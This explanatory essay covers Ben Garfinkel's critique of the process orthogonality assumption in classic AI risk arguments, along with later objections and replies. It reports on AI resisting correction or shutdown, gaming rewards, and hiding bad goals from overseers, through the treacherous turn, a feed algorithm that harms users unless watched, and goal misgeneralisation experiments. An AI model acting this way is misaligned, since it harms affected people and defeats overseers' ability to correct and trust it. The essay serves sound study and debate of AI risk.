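# Ben Garfinkel's critique of process orthogonality in classic AI risk arguments

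## The classic AI risk argument and the orthogonality thesis

Ben Garfinkel researches the governance of artificial intelligence and is the executive director of GovAI, a research organisation in that field. Between 2018 and 2020, while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that the best-known case for treating AI as a threat to human survival relies on a mistaken picture of how people build AI, in which engineers first make a machine intelligent and then give it a goal. He called the assumption behind this picture the process orthogonality thesis, after the older orthogonality thesis, which he accepts.

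The case Garfinkel had in mind comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed it in a series of essays. Bostrom, a philosopher and the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, gave it its fullest form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a podcast interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris in 2020, Garfinkel said that reading *Superintelligence* first drew him into the field. Newer arguments for AI risk existed by the time of the interview, but many amounted to a couple of blog posts. The classic arguments were long enough to examine properly, and people were still changing careers because of them.

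### Goals, capabilities and rewards

Garfinkel uses "goal" loosely. A system has a goal if it is useful to explain its behaviour as an attempt to bring something about, as when we say that a chess program is trying to win. The system need not be conscious or feel desire. A capability is a task that the system can perform, and a system becomes more capable as it performs more tasks or performs them better. Bostrom also distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else.

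Much of modern AI depends on reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task without being told how to do it and receives a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to do better next time, and enough rounds of this can produce great skill. The rule that turns behaviour into a score is the reward function. In the simplest case, a programmer writes it by hand, and it may fail to capture what the programmer wanted. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give an example in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk. The designers of a system for playing a boat-racing video game rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race.

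### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." If intelligence and goals were plotted on perpendicular axes, almost every point would represent a mind that could exist. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. His examples of ends are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating decimals of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows for some marginal exceptions. A system with very low intelligence might lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

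A machine could predict very accurately what its owner meant and what people would judge to be good, and still choose its actions by some other standard. This is how the orthogonality thesis answers the natural objection that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would surely also see what is right, or at least what its makers had meant. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that this objection appears regularly in opinion pieces, and that he disagrees with it.

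Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs never motivate action without a desire, but he does not need Hume to be right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He also does not need to claim that every goal is reasonable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, which is all that Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires.

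The *Orthogonality Thesis* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, gives a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form is that any computationally tractable goal could be pursued by some possible agent. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be convoluted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and that pursuing the goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it.

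The argument for the strong form starts with a hypothetical in which aliens credibly offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People could easily work out how to make a great many paperclips while still remembering to eat. The job therefore takes only ordinary reasoning, which an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do without the bribe. The agent would search for the plan with the highest expected score on a function that rates outcomes. Replacing a function that counts paperclips with one that measures human welfare would leave the agent doing the same kind of search. The claim excludes goals that nobody could pursue even if paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

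The strong form would be false if, for instance, a mind could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and that blind spot made it worse at thinking in general. Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a related objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They accept the thesis for Bostrom's narrow, means-to-ends intelligence. But they argue that a machine able to escape human control would need general intelligence of the human sort, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds. On this view, the risk argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

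Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. This seems a fair reply, since the ability to reflect on one's goals defeats the argument for risk only if reflection reliably leads to benign goals, and Müller and Cannon do not show that it does. The Arbital entry records a different doubt from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested that only some goals may be able to survive reflection in powerful real systems, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. If so, the orthogonality thesis would be false and the outlook for humans would be worse.

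The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds could exist. The Arbital entry states that the thesis has the form "there exists at least one possible agent", and that it implies nothing about whether any researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a kind machine. The thesis also need not hold for every type of design. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can only be made to care about functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to give a goal about the outside world. Bostrom similarly cautions in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy in practice, "even if we knew how to construct the intelligence part."

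In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tried to bring the thesis closer to engineering by arguing that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any goal. This claim is also about what builders could do. The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't support Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence devoted to calculating pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. Bales and colleagues discuss this gap, drawing on AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that safety will depend on the goals future systems actually develop. Human intentions, training materials and technical limits will all constrain those goals. An argument for catastrophe must therefore also explain how a real system would acquire its goal.

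### From superintelligence to catastrophe

The classic argument does contain such an account, though a brief one. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Garfinkel (2018) identified a "standard disaster scenario" that recurs in the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others. With Bostrom's reasoning filled in, the scenario has four steps.

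1. A single AI system jumps in capability. Within a short time it goes from roughly human level to far beyond any person or any other machine.
2. Its makers supply it with a goal. They do this after the jump, when the intelligence is already in place. The goal is a simple one, and it leaves out most of what they care about.
3. The system works out what would help it to achieve the goal. For nearly any goal, more resources would help and being shut down would hinder, so it tries to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
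4. Nobody is strong enough to stop it, and the result is a catastrophe that nobody intended.

The usual illustration is a paperclip factory. In Garfinkel's telling, the owner finds a superintelligent AI on the doorstep, writes "maximize paperclip production" on a piece of paper and puts it in the machine's slot for goals. The AI concludes that the way to make the most paperclips is to take over the world's resources and turn them all into paperclips, and by then it is too capable for anyone to interfere. This toy example is meant to show how an innocent instruction could go wrong when something extremely competent carries it out, and no one offers it as a prediction.

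The idea of an AI with a slot for its goal does have respectable precedents. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the standard model of AI: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." The formal agents that the Arbital entry offers as proof of orthogonality are also equations with a blank for the goal, though they need impossible amounts of computing power. These equations are good evidence that many combinations of mind and goal are possible, but poor evidence about how a machine that someone has to train will end up with one of them.

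Step 1 goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design an even better machine. Without the orthogonality thesis, one could hope that the intelligence gained in step 1 would bring decent goals with it, and that a careless instruction in step 2 would do no harm.

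Step 3 relies on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, becoming smarter, better technology, and more resources. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to driving, where people have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. The machine doesn't need ill will towards anyone or an instinct for survival. An agent that places no value on its own existence can still have a reason to preserve itself, because its goal is more likely to be achieved if it survives.

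Modest goals may not avoid the problem. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it had nothing better to do and checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

These are tendencies, and Bostrom's account of them has more caveats than popular versions of the argument. His case for *unlimited* resource-gathering concerns a superintelligence without serious rivals. An agent that has competitors of similar strength, or that lacks efficient ways to use raw materials, may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes. Step 3 is therefore most alarming only if step 1 has already happened as described. Later philosophers have also examined each tendency and reached mixed conclusions. Bales and colleagues cite one argument that a machine might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling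 its improved successor's goals.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) considers two cases for step 4. If the AI already has a "decisive strategic advantage", attempts to stop it fail. If it does not have one yet, it may behave well and hide its plans until it does, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour during testing would then be weak evidence of good goals.

### The deadline

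If events happen in this order, the goal has to be right the first time, because nobody can count on noticing a mistake and replacing the goal later. Bostrom's list of convergent aims includes preserving one's present goals. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed, so it has a reason to resist correction.

The deadline picture follows from this. In this picture, people who want capable machines advance capabilities until they reach superintelligence, while a smaller group works separately on how to give such a machine the right goals. Things may go well if the smaller group finishes first, but otherwise the machine gets the wrong goals. In a 2015 TED talk excerpted by the Daily Grail, Bostrom described two challenges, making superintelligent AI and making it safe. He worried that somebody would solve the first without having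 solved the second, and he wanted the solution to this "control problem" worked out in advance. "We may only ever get one shot at this," he says in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website.

The same thinking shapes the advice in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, which opens under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". As the reading-group post *Superintelligence 29* summarises it, people should turn to time-sensitive problems first, because an answer about AI safety is worth much more if it comes early, while many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait for later and better-equipped minds. In the Noema interview *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom even suggested that if superintelligence did not arrive until the second half of the century, there might be time to develop a group of cognitively enhanced humans who could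 take on the control problem. He did not regard the date as wholly fixed, and *Superintelligence* discusses how one might speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but he did treat work on AI capabilities and work on control as separate.

The deadline is a reason for urgency only if someone could finish the work on capability before the work on goals. The orthogonality thesis does not settle whether anyone could, because it is about which minds are possible.

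## Garfinkel's argument, 2018 to 2020

In the standard disaster scenario, a system becomes generally capable and then somebody gives it a goal. Garfinkel pointed out in his 2018 talk that machine learning research mostly reverses this order. Loosely speaking, researchers start with a goal, or at least a way to give feedback, and the system becomes more capable as that feedback directs its behaviour. For example, a program that learns chess from wins and losses is trained to win from its first game, when it still plays badly.

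He also asked why human preferences should be such an obstacle. The paperclip stories rest on the assumption that preferences are too subtle for anyone to state precisely, so a machine will end up with a crude version of them. But researchers had already trained machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can state precisely how to do. The helicopter is the more useful example because the system has to act well, whereas a machine that merely recognised human preferences might still act on something else, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

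Garfinkel told his audience to treat these points with caution because he was not a technical researcher, and he did not consider them decisive. The point about order is not decisive, because a defender of the classic argument could swap the two steps. In that version, somebody specifies a bad goal at the start and leaves it unchanged while capability grows until the system is dangerous. To answer it, Garfinkel needed the stronger claim that goals and capabilities are not separate in the first place.

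### Process orthogonality

He made the stronger claim in the slides *Unpacking Classic Arguments for AI Risk* and in the interview with Lempel and colleagues, which came out in July 2020, about nine months after the first recording session. In the slides, he defines the process orthogonality thesis as the claim that "the process of imbuing a system with capabilities" is orthogonal to "the process of imbuing a system with goals". He explained what he meant in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread that followed the interview, but admitted that his thinking about it was "a bit fuzzy".

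Garfinkel wrote that any agent comes about through a series of changes. Programmers who write an AI system by hand add, edit and delete lines of code. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. In evolution, the changes are genetic mutations. If process orthogonality were true, these changes would fall fairly cleanly into those that affect what the agent is trying to do and those that affect how well it can do it. He thinks that a great many changes do both. This opposing claim, entanglement, is about what commonly happens, so a few exceptions would not refute it.

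The slides gave four examples, of which a thermostat is the simplest. Connecting a thermometer to a heater, so that the heater comes on when the room is cold, gives the device its goal of keeping the room warm and, at the same time, its entire ability to do so. Once the thermostat works, however, turning its dial from 18 to 21 degrees changes the goal and leaves the ability much as it was. Builders can therefore sometimes make a machine's goal adjustable largely separately from its ability, within the narrow range of things that it can already do.

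OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, is a better example of entanglement. Its earliest policies would have played more or less randomly, giving an observer little reason to describe it as trying to win. The same training adjustments that made its play more skilful would also have made it more recognisably an attempt to win. Garfinkel similarly sees no clean line between "capability genes" and "goal genes" in the evolution of the human brain. For example, a mutation that made our ancestors care more about what others thought of them might also have made them better at learning from others.

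The remaining example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue searched possible continuations of a game and scored the position at the end of each one with an evaluation function. A commenter in the thread objected that most of the progress had come from general advances in computing, and that the evaluation function came later.

Garfinkel conceded part of this. He wrote that he would not be surprised if a minus sign somewhere in the code could turn Deep Blue into a machine that looks as if it is trying to lose. The best positions would then get the worst scores, and the same search would avoid them. He expected the new machine to be worse at losing than the original was at winning, but perhaps still quite capable, so the two processes can be separated to some degree. Some loss of skill seems likely because the evaluation function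 contains chess knowledge as well as a goal. For example, giving a high score to positions with an exposed enemy king partly defines the program's goal and partly reflects knowledge of how to achieve it.

The same commenter brought up DeepMind's work on Atari, in which one general learning method succeeded at many different games. Because the method works with any score, it looks much like a capability that exists before a goal is chosen. Garfinkel replied that some research and engineering is useful for a wide variety of systems, as better hardware has been, but that a particular agent's goals and capabilities still take shape together during training. This seems right about individual agents. But he also concedes that some progress is general, and the deadline picture is partly about the field as a whole, where chips and training methods can improve before anyone has decided what goals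 the next system should have.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a goal. The commenter proposed to ignore instrumental goals and look only at final ones. On that view Deep Blue's goal is to win, a reinforcement-learning agent's goal is to maximise its score, and neither changes as the system improves. Garfinkel replied that the distinction is fuzzy in practice, and he was not optimistic about finding a more formal definition. He doubted, for instance, that "What's my cat's utility function?" has a principled answer. In his view, evolution and engineers select behaviours, and people use goals and capabilities to summarise those behaviours loosely. The drawback of this defence is that if a goal is only a summary of behaviour, it is not very surprising that goals change when behaviour does, and one still has to ask whether a very capable system would behave safely.

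### The house-cleaning robot

In a companion set of slides, *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Garfinkel observes that systems with simple goals are often easier to create than systems with nuanced goals, but many jobs that people want to automate require nuanced goals. One is house cleaning, which he uses in the interview and the thread to show how entanglement works.

Suppose engineers train a robot in a simulated living room, with a hand-coded reward function that gives one point for each gram of dust the robot removes. The numbers here are invented. In an hour, careful cleaning collects 40 grams. The sofa has four cushions, each with 15 grams of dust inside. A robot that tears them open has time to collect only 30 grams from the floor, but it gets another 60 from the cushions and scores 90. The reward function has no term for damage, so the robot loses no points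 for ruining the sofa.

| Behaviour (invented scores) | Dust only | 10 points off per torn cushion | 20 points off per torn cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful cleaning | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Tearing up the cushions | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Beating the books until they fall apart | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Early in training, the robot moves aimlessly and scores very little. When it happens to snag a cushion, dust spills out and the score goes up, so the training algorithm makes that kind of movement more likely. After enough sessions the robot goes straight for the sofa, and it becomes useful to describe it as trying to get the cushions open. The same adjustments have made it better at opening cushions and given it the goal of opening them. The engineers can watch this happen in the simulation. Garfinkel expects such a mistake to be clear probably before the robot learns to operate a door knob, and well before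 it learns how to take over the world.

The engineers would naturally respond by penalising damage. If they take off 10 points per cushion, tearing up the cushions still scores higher than careful cleaning, by 50 to 40. If they take off 20, the cushions are safe, but the robot now scores highest by beating the books until they fall apart. The engineers could add a penalty for damaging books, then another for whatever the robot ruins next. Eventually, they will do better to have people judge examples of the robot's behaviour, and to train a second system to predict those judgements and supply the reward. Researchers call this reward modelling, one of the alignment techniques Garfinkel has in mind.

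The engineers never have a system that is excellent at cleaning houses and lacks only the right goal, because being good at cleaning houses includes leaving the sofa intact.

### More general systems

Garfinkel thought the pattern would hold for general systems as well as for a robot with one job. He expected fairly continuous progress, which would blur the line between narrow and general systems. Over several years, developers would do countless training runs on systems with intermediate ability in many kinds of work, and would have many chances to find flaws in their methods. He expected them to have moved beyond hand-coded rewards by the time anyone could build a broadly superintelligent agent. He accepted that the risk would presumably be higher if progress were more sudden, so his reassurance about general systems depends heavily on his separate doubts about the jump in step 1 of the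 classic argument.

Another commenter asked him to consider the algorithm that chooses which posts a Facebook user sees, which has a crude reward and a great deal of data. Garfinkel assumed for simplicity that the reward is the length of the user's session. He said he would be surprised if this algorithm threatened human survival, even with tremendous amounts of data and computing power, though it might cause addiction or polarisation. He argued that because sessions are short, training would not give it long-run objectives, and that learning to manipulate the outside world would take a huge amount of strange exploration, mostly of policies that score badly.

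The commenter replied that Facebook would want to reward engagement over a much longer period. A post that draws someone into hours of argument with a troll lengthens today's session but may also drive them off the site for months. The reply is good because it gives the company a commercial reason to remove one of the features Garfinkel found reassuring.

### From entanglement to the deadline

Garfinkel said he had conflated some distinct ideas in the interview, and he separated them in the thread. One is that if an agent's goals develop along with its capabilities, they start to show in its behaviour while it is still too weak to do serious harm, so its developers are more likely to notice a problem. Besides entanglement, this requires that somebody is looking and that a weak system's behaviour is a fair guide to a strong system's. For example, inspection would not catch a robot that tore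 up cushions only when it was alone in the house.

The bottleneck claim concerns the limits of hand-coded rewards. Garfinkel argued that in many settings, almost any reward function a programmer could write will either look inappropriate before training begins or soon prove inappropriate. Sane people will not go ahead with such systems until they have worked out alignment techniques to some degree, and they have strong incentives to develop these techniques because the systems would be useful.

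This argument does not depend on entanglement. Even if engineers could build a perfectly competent house cleaner and add a goal afterwards, they would have no use for it until they had a decent goal to give it. But the argument assumes that the people who deploy a system will notice and care about whatever its reward leaves out. Garfinkel himself gives the example of a predictive policing system whose only goal is accuracy, although its users implicitly also want to avoid a disparate impact on different groups. A police force could find such a system useful enough to deploy and not notice the harm for years.

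Garfinkel concluded from visibility and the bottleneck that AI developers face less of an external deadline than the classic arguments suggest. If developers need better alignment techniques to build the most useful systems, capability cannot simply advance ahead of a separate group's work on goals. But this follows only if hand-coded rewards cannot produce dangerous systems either, and if the techniques that get developers past the bottleneck make systems safe as well as useful.

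Garfinkel's conclusion could hold even if alignment is hard. He thought the more important question was whether people without good alignment techniques would unwittingly build something deadly. If they would go without robot cleaners instead, the risk of an accident could be low even if the techniques were very hard to develop.

Entanglement alone does not make the resulting goals good. The boat-racing system that circled to collect points acquired its skill and its unwanted goal in the same training, and the skills and goals of the robot that tears up cushions are just as entangled as those of a careful one. Garfinkel's optimism also depends on the expectation that people will notice bad goals and have better methods available.

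Garfinkel therefore set out what a catastrophe would still require. Training methods that looked promising, such as those that learn human preferences, would have to produce murderous systems anyway, and people would have to miss the problem until such a system existed. He doubted both conditions. He thought a method of learning preferences would need to be really terrible to result in anything like mass murder, though he allowed that mesa-optimization, in which a trained system pursues a goal of its own, might count against this. He also expected that if a technique tended to produce deceptive systems, people would see failed or harmless deceptions first. He presented these views as intuitions, and his confidence in early warnings depended heavily on progress being continuous.

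### Accepting one thesis and rejecting the other

Process orthogonality does not follow from the orthogonality thesis, though the commenter who raised Deep Blue admitted to having assumed that it did. The orthogonality thesis is about which points on Bostrom's two axes are possible, not how a developer gets to them. Process orthogonality would mean that each change the developer makes moves the system along one axis at a time.

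Entanglement means that many changes to a system alter its capabilities and goals together. Developers who mostly make such changes might still reach almost any combination of capabilities and goals through a different series of changes, so the orthogonality thesis can be true while process orthogonality is false. Process orthogonality could also be true while the orthogonality thesis is false, if a machine had a separate component for goals that accepted only a few of them.

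The commenter also mentioned psychopaths, whose values can be very unlike other people's without any apparent loss of ability. This is some evidence that ability and values can combine in unusual ways, but not that evolution first made human brains clever and then supplied the values. The commenter came to agree that the example was relevant only to the older orthogonality thesis.

Someone who conflates the two theses can conclude too quickly that because a superintelligence could have almost any goal, ours would probably have a bad one. That inference treats the goal as if it were chosen at random after the intelligence was complete. Without process orthogonality, one has to ask which goals a particular kind of training tends to produce, and the answer could be encouraging or alarming.

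In a later comment, Garfinkel wrote that he did not consider the orthogonality thesis or the instrumental convergence thesis incorrect as traditionally formulated. He objected that they are "not nearly sufficient to establish a high level of risk", although many presentations had treated them as nearly sufficient. He thought he might not have stressed this enough in the interview and slides. He was responding to a commenter who considered both theses, along with eventual fast progress, essential to any argument for AI risk, and who saw the classic arguments as more incomplete than mistaken. Garfinkel partly disagreed, writing that if growth is unlikely to speed up in a sudden, extreme and localised way, the classic arguments also contain a mistaken premise.

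### Garfinkel's overall view in 2020

When asked in the thread for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, Garfinkel estimated 0.1 to 1 percent but did not say how he derived it. He believed this was on the low end among people who worked on the long-term risks of AI, though not uniquely low. In his companion slides, he cites a 2017 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that machines able to do all human cognitive work would lead to an outcome about as bad as extinction. He also describes dangers that have little to do with a machine's goals, including war between great powers and a lasting shift towards totalitarianism.

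Garfinkel considered even his own figure more than high enough to justify a lot of work. In his 2018 talk, he had estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in view, and ranked these fields far above most others one might choose. In 2020 he still regarded both as high priorities.

Garfinkel also thought it at least plausible that researchers should concentrate on scenarios with a sudden jump in capability, even if these were relatively unlikely, though he was uncomfortable with the idea. He was still drawn to a simpler worry behind the classic arguments, that people might build systems more powerful than themselves and fail to notice a subtle but extremely important difference between the systems' goals and their own. He was not sure whether anyone could turn that intuition into a rigorous argument.

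## Objections and replies from 2020

Some of Garfinkel's critics denied that the classic writers on AI risk had assumed process orthogonality. Others accepted that goals and capabilities develop together but did not see why this should make AI safer.

### Did the classic authors assume it?

One critic, who responded to the interview with 80 minutes of recorded presentations, argued that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacks appear neither in *Superintelligence* nor in the debate about intelligence explosions between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The dispute is hard to settle because a spoken interview contains few references to particular passages.

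The classic texts contain evidence for both sides on process orthogonality. Bostrom's remark about knowing how to construct "the intelligence part" suggests that the intelligence comes separately, as does some writers' talk of "loading" a utility function into an already intelligent machine. But Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a system that has a goal while it is still too weak to take over, so he cannot have thought that the goal always comes last. Garfinkel claimed only that the deadline picture appears in "some of the classic presentations", and a few passages are enough to support that claim. The critic's objection applies more strongly to listeners who took the interview as a refutation of the whole book.

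A commenter in the question-and-answer thread made a different complaint about fairness, objecting to a slide that suggested people had only recently noticed problems with the classic arguments. Garfinkel replied that he had not meant this, and that Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. He also thought the classic picture no longer guided most safety research. When he raised its problems with safety researchers, few disagreed much, though he noted that the ones he knew were not a random sample. The picture had more influence outside that group, including on people choosing careers.

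The commenter who considered the classic theses essential to any argument for AI risk thought that people had applied them too literally. For example, he thought there may be a good abstract argument that sufficiently capable AI will eventually make progress very fast, but that people were wrong to conclude that the speed-up must happen suddenly and inside one machine. He compared the classic arguments to the early stage of a science, when researchers have a vague picture but not yet the details. He also thought that because newer arguments for AI risk reuse the old theses, people should be more confident that the early writers got some basic things right.

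This is a reasonable defence of the early writers, but it concedes most of Garfinkel's point. The commenter agreed that we need a further reason to think the orthogonality thesis will apply to the way people actually develop AI. Garfinkel also offered a version of the worry that doesn't rely on the classic theses. He argued that safety failures already happen, and that because future systems will have far more power and responsibility, their failures should do correspondingly more damage.

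A bolder defence is that the classic arguments are about what any superintelligence would have to be like, not about current machine learning. On this view, if today's methods don't produce systems that pursue goals, they won't produce superintelligence either, so how engineers would train a house-cleaning robot is irrelevant. This may protect the claim that a superintelligence would seek resources, but it does not show which final goal the machine would have, because that can't be predicted without considering the process that produces the goal.

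Some defenders reply that ignorance of the process is itself a reason for worry. The classic theses were aimed at people who expected a clever machine to be harmless by default. Such a person is like someone watching a stranger roll a many-sided die that is loaded in some unknown way. If they first believe that only one face brings disaster, and then learn that only one face avoids it, they should become much more worried, even though the die is not fair. Garfinkel answers such arguments with an example about cars. Almost all possible ways to put together a car would leave it without a steering wheel, but we can infer little from this about the cars on the road, because manufacturers want cars that steer. Engineers are likewise trying to load the die towards the safe face, so the count of faces is good evidence only for someone who knows nothing about how well they are doing.

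The name "orthogonality" may have made it easier to infer from what minds are possible to what minds are likely. In statistics, people often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", so a reader could take Bostrom's thesis to mean that we can learn nothing about a machine's probable goals from its intelligence. In one informal online poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose an answer like this. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly mattered, but some people who knew the term seem to have taken it for a claim about probability.

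### A version for machine learning

An AI safety researcher later defined process orthogonality more precisely. Suppose developing a system involves two subprocesses, possibly running at the same time, one that builds in intelligence and one that builds in goals. Process orthogonality holds if the level of intelligence produced by the first, or the goals produced by the second, could vary widely without much effect on how well the other subprocess works. This version has to be judged separately for each way of building AI, and it fits some much better than others.

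It fits a simple search program well. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, tries out many possible continuations of a game and favours moves that tend to lead to high-scoring outcomes. Reversing the scores produces a program that is very good at finding ways to lose. It fits Deep Blue, which has built-in chess knowledge, less well.

Ordinary training fits process orthogonality even less well. If an agent's only task is to press a button whenever it lights up, the agent will never need to learn to plan, no matter how long it trains. Developers who want a very capable agent must therefore choose among tasks demanding enough to produce one. The training data also affects both capabilities and goals, since an agent cannot acquire a goal about things that never appear in its data in any form.

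In one intermediate case, engineers would train one system to make plans and another to score them, then connect the two. This sounds a lot like a slot for goals, but the second system can only score plans it can interpret, so training the two together would have significant advantages. Process orthogonality might also be mostly true of a method that trains a system on a vast amount of text and then towards particular goals, though how cleanly those stages separate is an empirical question.

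Even if process orthogonality is false, training may produce dangerous goals. In Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, an agent seeks survival and resources because it works out that they would help it achieve its goals. Training could also make an agent value these things for their own sake because agents that do so score better, much as evolution gave humans a fear of death that doesn't depend on reasoning. This depends on the training environment. For instance, an agent that never had a chance to improve itself in training would not acquire self-improvement as a final goal in this way.

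### The unhappy valley

The bottleneck claim implies that people will not use many kinds of system until alignment techniques reach a certain standard. But techniques could reach that standard before they are good enough to make the systems safe. Garfinkel called this possible stage the unhappy valley.

City planning is one of the jobs for which he thought hand-coded rewards would clearly fail. Suppose a city instead trains a planning system on residents' ratings of its proposals. This system is much better than one that only minimises commuting times, which might propose a road through every park. However, residents can rate only what they notice, so the system learns to favour plans that look good for five years but leave huge repair bills for later, or that send floodwater to the next town. Officials find its plans better than their old ones and put it in charge, so they have passed the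 bottleneck even though the system still has the wrong goal.

The city planner example partly supports Garfinkel's view that people would notice a bad goal in time, because people can discover the unpaid repair bills and replace the system, at some cost. The valley is much more dangerous if the first serious sign of a bad goal comes after people can no longer replace anything.

### Goals that pass every test

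Mesa-optimization is a reason to expect signs of misalignment to appear late. A supporter of the argument compared it in the thread to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced creatures that pursue many other things. Training might similarly select a system for its score and produce one that pursues something else. For example, a robot whose goal is a clean house and a robot whose goal is a house that looks clean to its supervisors may behave identically as long as the supervisors see everything, in which case training would not favor the first robot.

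This objection is compatible with entanglement, since the robot's goal and skill still develop together. The problem appears later, when the robot enters a new situation in which its skill still works but its goal leads to behaviour its makers did not intend. One researcher pointed out that if capabilities and goals always carried over to new situations together, much of the argument for this kind of misalignment would fail. The worry therefore depends on something like process orthogonality being true of how systems generalise, even if it is false of how they learn. Garfinkel's examples are mostly about learning, so they do not rule this out.

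In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel said that nobody had yet worked out the case for mesa-optimization in enough detail. He also thought it plausible that systems learn the wrong goals because they are too unsophisticated to represent the right ones, in which case more training might fix this. The supporter in the thread conceded that the argument needed to be more precise, and hoped that more powerful systems might provide early demonstrations.

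In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published examples of what they called goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes one of their experiments, in which an agent learned to use keys to open chests. It acquired the goal of collecting keys alongside the goal of opening chests, and in an environment with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. In another 2022 experiment, by Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then chopped them down so fast in a new environment that it caused deforestation.

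These agents have goals in Garfinkel's loose sense. The experiments are evidence that a goal can look right in training and turn out to be wrong elsewhere, but not that the agents searched internally for ways to achieve their goals, as a mesa-optimizer would, or hid anything. Thorstad also argues that such mistakes become rarer and less extreme as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, and that any current language model could explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. His first point resembles Garfinkel's suggestion about sophistication. The second is weaker, because a system that can explain what its makers wanted might still pursue something else, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

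A system that understands how its own goal differs from its makers' goal could also conceal the difference. Bostrom's treacherous turn involves such concealment. One commenter agreed with Garfinkel that capabilities and goals are intertwined but did not think this substantially affected the classic argument. He argued that a system could seem aligned throughout its training, while people constantly corrected it, and reveal a slight error in its goal only once it was extremely powerful. He added that being the most powerful agent on earth is unlike any situation developers could create in training.

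Garfinkel replied that there would probably be early warnings, and a second commenter explained why there might not be. The commenter gave the example of the algorithm behind the Facebook feed, which after much more training might learn that depressed users spend longer on the site, and then make users depressed except when an engineer might notice. A system that can predict what would alarm people has a reason to avoid doing it while they can still switch the system off. There would therefore be an early warning only if the system did something alarming before it could make such predictions, and the commenter didn't think anyone could be very confident either way.

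Garfinkel did not respond to this follow-up in the thread. His expectation still seems plausible if there is a long stage in which systems can attempt deception but can't do it well. If that stage is short, or nobody observes it, people may take the absence of further failures as a sign that the problem has gone away.

### How much depends on gradual progress

Garfinkel said that whether AI will emerge suddenly is one of the most important questions in deciding how pessimistic to be about it. If it does, there may be only one training run that matters, in which the system looks harmless at the start and takes over the world at the end.

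The first commenter asked whether progress would be gradual enough to prevent one group from getting far ahead. If a group built a generally intelligent system a few months before anyone else, and put it in control of many narrower systems, those months might be enough. Garfinkel expected people to automate this kind of control in stages too. He thought smoother progress makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, but was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen.

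He did not expect several powerful systems to keep one another in check. He wrote that if most of them were badly misaligned, humans could no more rely on conflict between them for protection than endangered gorillas could rely on wars between human communities. He thought the main benefit of gradual progress was the chance to learn from weaker systems. But even if progress took many years, developers could still learn little about a fault that appears only when a system can get away with it.

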